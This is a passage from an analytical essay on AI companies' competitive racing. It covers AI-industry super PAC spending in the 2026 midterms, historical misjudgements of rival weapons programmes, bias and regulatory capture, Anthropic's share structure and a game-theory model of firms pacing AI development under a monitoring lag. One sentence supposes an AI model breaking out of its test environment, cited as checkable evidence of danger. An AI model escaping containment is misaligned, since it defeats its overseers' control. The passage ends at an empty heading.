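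A group can also influence politicians by frightening them. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent heavily in 2024 and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. Congress passed a major crypto law the next year. The Trump administration also wanted that law, so the timing doesn't prove that the spending caused it. But a politician who has watched a colleague lose may avoid a fight even if no one spends money against her. Studies of advertising can't detect this effect, but it is probably the best reason to match an opponent's spending, because a lawmaker who expects help is harder to scare.

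### Two networks of AI money

AI investors and executives copied Fairshake's approach in August 2025, when they launched the super PAC Leading the Future. The group supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides the states' AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the other biggest donors. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

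This side also warned about ceding ground. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said at the launch that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI" (Fortune, 2025).

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to groups on the other side. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate.

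The condition that the money pay only for public education means less than it seems to. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs that back candidates (Axios, 2026), and money restricted to public education also frees other donors' money for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei himself gave $1 million to the network.

OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that Brockman supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity.

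Each network presents itself as a response to the other side. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, doubts that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for AI laws. Public First Action's organisers raised $20 million in ten days in June and credited a backlash against Leading the Future. This resembles Richardson's arms race, in which each side spends more in response to the other's spending.

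### The Bores race and the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). About a third of that went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a state lawmaker who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, as its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from the front of the field at the time and that the attack boosted his campaign. Bird and Peress would predict this effect for a candidate low in the polls, although they studied presidential races.

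Leading the Future ended up spending about $8 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent about $19 million for him. Despite the larger sum spent on his side, Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had been expected to win and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but the seat went to someone with similar AI policies.

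Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The results of some of the main contests were:

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (primary) | $19 million for Bores, $8 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
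| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |

The figures for the last three races come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.1 million rather than $4.8 million. Guardrails Alliance, a separate group, campaigns for stronger AI rules.

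Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. But many of them would have lost anyway in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Sides and colleagues estimate that each vote in a Senate race costs $200. At that rate, $4.8 million buys about 24,000 votes, too few to save a candidate from a large national swing.

High win rates are weak evidence that spending works. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their first 26 primaries, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already sure to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown also won, even though Fairshake spent most of $64 million trying to keep him from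 returning to the Senate.

The money may have mattered more in small primaries. In Texas, a Leading the Future affiliate paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination in a crowded field, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober might have won without that support, though. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

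### The price of matching

A side that matches its opponent's spending has to get the money from someone. After Obama's reversal, The Nation's *Jim Messina Visits Wall Street* described Messina discussing the super PAC with wealthy financiers and promising to be nice to their industry. Public First Action has a similar problem, because up to 40 percent of the money it had raised by late July came from one AI company, Anthropic. Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That is true, but a strict rule can still help a company that can meet it more easily than its rivals can. A better answer would be for the group to find more donors, so that it could disagree with Anthropic without risking so much of its funding.

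Matching also creates pressure to use the opponent's methods. Industry super PACs often run ads unrelated to their industry, as The Intercept (2026) reported, because few voters care about electing a friend of AI or crypto. An ad about immigration can help elect a supporter of AI safeguards, but it doesn't teach voters about AI. A group can match its opponent's spending without copying its methods if it names its donors, advertises on its own subject and accepts that some of its ads will be less effective. Obama tried to set a similar limit when he kept his officials away from the group with secret donors.

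Losing its impartial standing may hurt an AI company more than spending the money. Lawmakers rely on developers for evidence about what AI models can do, and they have reason to discount evidence from a company that funds one side. In his speech, Lasher treated Anthropic as just another special interest. OpenAI had given nothing, but he treated it the same way because its president was a leading donor to the other side. Abstaining therefore protects a company's reputation only if its leaders abstain too. Even then, no developer is neutral about its own industry, so outside testing would improve its credibility more than staying out of politics.

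These costs grow with the amount spent, but a party can get much of the benefit of matching its opponent while spending less. In the earlier example with loyal voters, a side facing $10 million wins 43 percent of the time if it spends nothing, 47 percent if it spends $5 million and 50 percent if it spends $10 million. The first $5 million recovers slightly more than half of the loss. A sensible policy would be to promise help to lawmakers the other side attacks, concentrate on primaries and minor offices, and not match money the opponent wastes on safe seats.

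### Limits, disclosure and public funding

An equal cap on spending would leave both sides' chances about the same and save most of the money. Britain caps what parties and candidates may spend before an election. American courts treat political spending as protected speech, which is why Obama talked about amending the Constitution. A cap on AI development would probably face a weaker constitutional objection, but people would lose more from it, because slowing AI also delays useful products, whereas halving the number of campaign ads deprives them of very little.

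Disclosure is easier to get than spending limits. It doesn't reduce spending, but it lets voters judge an ad by who paid for it and shows each side what the other is doing. Super PACs must report large purchases within 48 hours, or 24 hours just before an election. AI developers have no comparable duty to tell rivals when they start or stop training a model, and OpenAI's 11-day pause had been over for more than three weeks before its end became public. A developer can still publish its test results and political donations without waiting for anyone else.

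Public funding can replace donors only if candidates accept it. Since 1976 the US government has offered presidential nominees a grant for the general election if they agree to limit their spending. In 2008 John McCain took the grant of $84 million, but Barack Obama became the first major-party nominee to turn it down, because he could raise far more privately. Both nominees refused it in 2012. Governments could similarly offer AI developers computing power in return for meeting safety conditions, but the leading companies would have the least reason to accept because they can raise so much from investors.

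Two opponents can also agree on a limit themselves. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren pledged that if an outside group ran an ad that helped one of them, that candidate's campaign would give half the ad's cost to a charity of the other's choice. The pledge largely kept outside groups off television, even without their consent, because the penalty fell on the candidate they were trying to help. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a similar pledge covering political gifts by their executives and investors, who gave much of the AI money in 2026.

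## How do bias and capture distort the decision to compete?

The case for staying in a race depends on how close the rivals are and how careful they are compared with oneself. The people who judge these questions often gain from a particular answer, and bias can mislead them without their noticing. Capture occurs when their judgement, or a regulator's, shifts toward the interests of those who profit from the decision.

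### The German bomb

Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of this fear to mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". American bombs weren't due until a year later. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own. The fear also helped his case for a faster American programme.

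The Germans knew an atomic bomb was possible, but they thought it would be harder to build than the Americans did. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat that conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. In November 1944, a scientific team following the Allied armies through Europe found that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon. Groves seems to have stayed unconvinced until the following spring.

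Groves's caution was defensible up to a point. If a German bomb would have been a hundred times as bad as wasting the rest of the project's budget, a 1 percent chance of one was enough reason to continue. But someone who reasons this way should say that the chance is 1 percent rather than claim that the country is in a race. The calculation also leaves out any harm from continuing, such as the arms race with the Soviet Union that the physicist Niels Bohr already worried the bomb would start.

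Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler. He asked to leave when he learned, late in 1944, that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein says he was the only scientist there who left. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that others who had shared his original motive stayed most often because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The project kept nearly all its staff even though its purpose had changed from deterring a nuclear rival to attacking a country that had no bomb.

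### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets were far ahead in missiles. In August 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have between 200 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, depending on the agency, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. A CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives their forecasts for mid-1961.

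Better intelligence, much of it from satellite photographs, led the agencies to cut their figure for 1961 to between 10 and 25, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records. Even that was probably too high. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviets had deployed their first intercontinental missile on only four launchers, all at one site. (A few more stood at the test range.)

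| Soviet launchers | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later estimate of the actual number | 4 | 105–120 |

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* gives several reasons why the Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviets kept their bases secret while their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. To prove that the missiles didn't exist, the Americans would have had to photograph every place that could hide them. The military services also knew that a larger threat would affect their share of the defence budget. The Air Force, which stood to gain most, gave the highest estimates. But the Army and Navy competed with it for money, and their estimates for 1961 were still more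 than ten times too high, so self-interest explains only part of the mistake.

Such errors persist because good concealment can always explain a lack of sightings. In 1960 the Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that the lack of sightings was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. In September 1961 the Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, partly because it thought the country's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force. By then the United States was ahead in these missiles, and may have been since 1959.

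### The bomb that came early

Rivals can also be closer to success than they seem. On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA repeated its view that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the mistake mainly to the CIA's assumptions about Soviet uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had very little. But the CIA knew that a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany was producing 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. That much calcium implied that the Soviets could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than their known reserves could supply. The analysts discounted this evidence because they trusted the surveys.

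The CIA also based its timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project, although the Soviets had the help of spies and already knew that a bomb would work. Compton had used his own country as a model too, which led him to overestimate Germany. A company that corrects for alarmism by discounting every report about a rival would therefore underestimate the rival, as the CIA underestimated the Soviets.

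### Judging one's own side

People are no better at judging themselves, even when they have all the facts. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which pairs of business students negotiated over a lawsuit. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had half an hour to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

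In earlier experiments with this case, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants', which made agreement harder. In the 1997 experiment, the plaintiff's guess was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. In the earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

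*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. In one version of the experiment, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some people learned which side they were on before they read the file and others only afterwards. Pairs settled less often when they knew their side first. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this test and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. One of its analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect, so the bias may be weaker than the original results suggest.

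An AI company deciding whether it is the careful one is in much the same position as those students. Its staff know which side they are on before they look at the evidence. They may give more weight to the precautions they are proud of, such as detailed risk reports, than to those a rival does better.

The error can reverse the decision. Suppose A thinks its work does 40 percent as much harm as its rivals' work, while its rivals put the figure at 80 percent. If A left and its rivals replaced 67 percent of its work, as in the earlier Cournot market, total harm would rise by A's estimate and fall by its rivals' estimate. Both sides could be sincere, and their estimates differ by no more than those of the plaintiffs and defendants did.

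### Paying more than a dollar for a dollar

Competitors can also stay in a contest because of what they have already spent. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also pays and gets nothing. Shubik, who liked to play it at parties, reported that payments totalling three to five dollars were not uncommon, according to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011).

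Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A stops, it loses 95 cents. If A bids $1.05 and B gives up, A wins the dollar and loses only 5 cents. If B bids again and A then stops, A loses $1.05. So by raising its bid, A risks another 10 cents for a chance to be 90 cents better off, which is worthwhile if B is more than 10 percent likely to give up. B can then reason the same way, and the bids can pass any limit either bidder would have accepted at the start.

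Careful players of the dollar auction should foresee the risk of overpaying. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that no equilibrium of the game produces expected payments above the value of the prize. Shubik, who introduced the game, advised holding the auction when spirits were high, so that people would bid before they began to calculate.

An AI company that comes second can still sell its products, but the sums at stake are far larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public discloses $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

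These commitments make slowing down look more wasteful. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX alone about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That would come to about $1.7 billion over a six-week pause in training. Much of the money wouldn't be wasted, because the same chips can serve customers or run safety research. Anthropic also owes the rent whether or not it trains a new model, so the rent is no reason to train one. But the company has to earn enough to pay it, and a better model is the obvious way to do that.

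The two errors probably reinforce each other. A company that has spent billions because it believes it is more careful than its rivals would find it painful to conclude that one of them is just as careful, because its spending would then have mostly sped up the race.

### Who can overrule whom?

Investors can use a company's board, its share price or the threat of investing elsewhere to press it to go faster. Anthropic has tried to keep them from controlling its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

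Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) identifies the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit, but only shareholders can sue them for striking the wrong balance.

This structure protects the founders from outside investors but protects much less against the founders' own interests. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups own stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which reduces their financial interest but doesn't remove it. A founder with $10 billion of stock would still keep $2 billion, and would lose $200 million of that if the price fell by 10 percent.

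Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down on its own. Companies write these filings for investors, so they are a poor guide to what the founders believe. Anthropic did delay its next model on its own a few weeks later. But investors who bought shares because of the plan in the filing will expect the company to follow it.

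Employees can be as powerful as investors. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The outside directors owned no stock. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may have acted mostly out of loyalty, and the board explained its decision badly. Still, the board couldn't enforce that decision against employees who had a financial stake in the company.

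A company's staff can also become more favourable to the race without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees doubt that their company should be racing. If 30 percent of the doubters leave each year but only 10 percent of the others do, the doubters' share of the remaining staff falls from 30 to 17 percent in three years. New recruits would probably reduce it further, since people who object to the work are less likely to apply. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Their departure left OpenAI with fewer worried staff and a new competitor.

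People who leave can't influence their former colleagues if they have to keep quiet. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat not discuss his reasons for leaving, and Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

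### Using the race to block rules

Companies can use the fear of a rival to win policies they already want for other reasons. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America would lose the AI race to China if American companies couldn't train their models on copyrighted work. Newspapers and authors were then suing OpenAI over that practice. OpenAI may have been right about China, but like the Air Force in 1960, it was forecasting a threat that would justify giving it what it wanted.

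Politicians have reasons of their own to accept such forecasts. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Voters can blame a rule if a rival pulls ahead after it passes, but if the government passes no rule, nobody can observe how the rival would have responded to one.

### Using safety to shape rules

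The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition, which is one form of regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made that charge when Amodei called for a slower race in September 2026, writing, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic."

The charge is most convincing when a rule costs every company about the same. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million spends half of its revenue. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that such rules would slow competitors more than the leaders. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt to turn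 a temporary lead into "lasting institutional barriers".

The critics also point to timing and behaviour. Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Zhang argues that a slowdown would let the company present weaker revenue growth as responsibility. In the same essay Amodei supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. EconoTimes adds that a voluntary pause could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, or disguise a plateau in AI progress. (METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up counts against a plateau.)

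Karpf makes a stronger argument because he accepts that Amodei is sincere. He objects that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any part that hinders it. A law requiring the tests that Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Karpf would prefer that existing regulators hold companies liable for harm their products cause. He also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

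Anthropic has some evidence for its reply that the rules it supports would bring it more scrutiny. In 2025 it endorsed a California law whose heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law largely spares the newcomers in the example above. In September, Global Times could cite a report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, but since then Anthropic has delayed training a model and OpenAI has cancelled a release. OpenAI also says its pause hurt its competitive position, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from a unilateral slowdown.

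None of this fully answers Karpf, since such rules could still burden Anthropic's rivals more. The kind of slowdown a company favors is better evidence of self-interest. A cap on model capabilities would let followers catch up with the leader, while a limit on the rate of improvement would tend to keep the leader in front. Amodei has called for limiting the rate, the option a self-interested leader would choose. It might also be safer, since a fixed cap would be harder to set and maintain.

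The critics have interests too. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Chinese developers would benefit if the American companies' proposals failed. Sacks is a technology investor.

### How much should a motive count?

A motive doesn't show that an argument is wrong. It should make us rely less on the word of the person who has it.

Suppose we think it 20 percent likely that AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. An expert with nothing to gain would call for a slowdown 80 percent of the time if it were justified and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing that expert call for one should raise our estimate to 67 percent. A leading company might also call for one 80 percent of the time if it were justified, but 40 percent of the time if it weren't, because it would profit from the slowdown. Its call should raise our estimate to only 33 percent.

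Evidence that outsiders can check doesn't need to be discounted this way. If an AI model breaks out of its test environment, the logs are equally informative whether or not its developer wants a slowdown. The Air Force's interest in a bigger budget was a reason to doubt its forecast, but it took better intelligence to show that the forecast was wrong.

### Do the remedies work?

A competitor can set limits before it has a reason to break them. For example, a bidder in the dollar auction can choose a maximum before the first bid, when there is no loss to recover. The experiment that varied when people learned their roles modestly supports this idea. But a limit does little if the company can remove it when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A company could agree that any loosening takes effect only after a year, or only with the consent of people outside it,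 but it would then also take longer to correct its mistakes.

Outside reviewers can depend on the company they review, even though they have no product to sell. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. Karpf expects a similar problem if reviewers work inside AI companies without government backing. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Reviewers earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for one, and criticizing the company could hurt their chances.

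Changing who pays the reviewers can reduce bias. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Under the usual system, the factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI models are harder to measure than factory emissions, so a second team might not be able to tell whether the first had been too lenient.

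When a company publishes its reasons for a decision, outsiders can find errors in them, and writing the reasons down may help the company find errors itself. Babcock and colleagues asked some negotiators to list the weaknesses in their own case before they began. Only 1 of the 23 pairs given this task failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs that made no list. But those lists weren't public. A company that published the weaknesses in its case would help its critics and anyone who wanted to sue it, so it might admit only minor ones.

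An AI company could at least publish its internal disagreements. The 1960 missile estimate printed the Army's objection in a footnote, where officials could weigh it against the higher forecasts. A company's risk report could likewise print objections from its safety staff. If the company justifies its work by the danger of ceding ground, it could also publish how much of that work it expects rivals would do in its place, how much more harmful it thinks those rivals are, and what evidence would change its mind.

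Letting people without a stake decide whether to compete removes one source of error but not the others. British intelligence had no share of the American defence budget to protect. Using much the same evidence as the Americans, it judged Soviet long-range missiles more accurately than they did, but it judged medium-range missiles poorly. People without a stake also need their own access to the facts and the power to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's outside directors lacked that power in 2023. Anthropic's trustees may lack it too, if the founders and employees can overrule them.

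## When can rivals slow down together?

A company that judged its rivals accurately would still have to guess how they would respond if it slowed down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms can keep to a safe pace without an enforceable contract. Whether they can depends mostly on how dangerous the race is, but over a wide range of danger levels it depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

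### Two firms and a safety line

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made. Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. Once either firm's capability does, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one firm had exceeded the level of safety.

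Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. In their main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½. One unit of progress then multiplies a firm's own profits by 7.4 and divides its rival's by 2.7.

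The risk changes as the race goes on, so the model represents it with one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety line would be worth the same as it is under the changing risk. An effective hazard of 0.9 means a 59 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

Which outcomes are stable depends on how the effective hazard compares with two differences in profit growth. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves along the safety line, each firm's profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). When the effective hazard is lower than this, both firms would rather race together than pace together. If one firm slows down alone, it gives up more growth, (1−g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. When the effective hazard is higher than (1−g)α, a leader is better off slowing down even if its rival never does.

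| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The middle row exists only because the firms are rivals. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would be the same. A higher β lowers the bottom cutoff and leaves the top one unchanged. Fiercer rivalry therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because firms that take customers from each other gain less by racing together.

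### The same slowdown against two rivals

The example's effective hazard of 0.9 puts it in the middle row. One firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. Only the leader can reduce the danger, because the risk depends on whichever firm is further ahead.

Suppose the leader slows to half speed until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, the leader must then start racing again, having gained a short period of safety and lost its lead. Fudenberg and Koh value this at 0.3396 times the leader's starting rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the rival instead slows down once it draws level, both firms stay on the safety line permanently, and the slowdown is worth about 0.3699 by the same formulas.

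| | Rival joins once level | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| **Leader races** | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

This is the stag hunt again, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But the leader doesn't need to be very confident that its rival will join. By slowing down, it risks about 1.5 percent of its expected profits for a chance to gain 7 percent, which is worthwhile if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to join.

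The leader's task is harder in practice, because even a willing rival keeps racing until it has caught up. The leader therefore can't tell whether the rival will join until the lead is gone, and the bigger the lead, the more the leader loses by giving it up. In the example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would do better to race than to slow down at once, even if it were certain the rival would join.

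Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then gives a firm less advantage over those that keep pace with safety. Patience also helps, since the worst risks of a race come late. But if the firms are already too far above the safety line, they keep racing even when they are level with each other, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would itself be dangerous.

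The model probably makes firms look more reckless than they would be, because its firms care about a disaster only if it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the wider harm would favour pacing. In other ways, the model makes slowing down together look too easy. For example, it includes only two firms. With three, one that refused to slow down could keep the frontier moving by itself.

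### What a firm can do before anyone notices

In the setup so far, each firm can see the other's progress immediately. But AI companies usually have models that outsiders haven't seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag, L. A new capability stays hidden for that long, and then the firm deploys it, earns money from it and reveals it.

Each firm keeps to the safe pace until it sees a sign that its rival has not, and then races from then on. If firms observe each other with a lag, one that secretly starts racing builds a lead of L(1−g) before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. The firm that cheated keeps its extra profits until a disaster happens.

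Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is no longer than a threshold, L*, at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. The model's formulas give these thresholds for the firms in the example, if the hazard is constant once a firm has crossed the safety line:

| Hazard | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
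| 1 or more | Any |

If one unit of time is a year, the threshold is about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, but lags of that size are realistic, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for at least six months before releasing it. A moderate hazard leaves little room for delay, so rivals who disagree about whether the danger is serious need quick information the most. With any lag at all, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, however high the hazard.

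### How slight mistrust spreads

Fudenberg and Koh's firms know each other's motives. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons without knowing how costly the other would find it. Nearly every kind of country would most like neither to arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few would arm whatever the other did.

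Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A country that arms alone gains 0.5 before paying that cost, and one that is left unarmed while its rival arms loses 12. Only countries with a cost below 0.5 will arm regardless, and they make up just 5 percent. But a country facing a 5 percent chance of an armed rival does better to arm if its own cost is below about 1.1, which raises the share to 11 percent. That new risk persuades countries with slightly higher costs, and so on:

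5% → 11% → 17% → 25% → 34% → 44% → 55% → 69% → 84% → 100%

Every country arms, although 95 percent of them would have preferred that nobody did. This can happen even if no country misreads its rival, as long as each knows that its rival is making the same calculation.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can prevent an arms race, even when lying carries no penalty and no promise is binding. If countries can exchange messages before deciding whether to arm, and countries certain to arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The messages can prevent the race by helping countries tell some kinds of rival apart. Talk doesn't guarantee this result, because a country that expects everyone else to ignore the messages has no reason to listen to them.

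To slow AI development together, companies would need to believe that their rivals are willing to slow down too, and to find out quickly if they aren't. Several arrangements are meant to help, but few were in operation by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | In operation | Only promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Nothing | Government-backed tools for slowing AI |
| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic, voluntarily | A legal duty for every frontier developer |
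| White House Accord | Signed by six companies, with no legal force | Possible laws later |
| Speed limit | A 14-day wait at Anthropic, as an experiment | A 60- to 90-day wait, set by law |
| Antitrust protection | None specific to AI safety | New guidance or an exemption |
| OpenAI's charter | A published promise | Help for a rival close to success |

### What the letter told rivals

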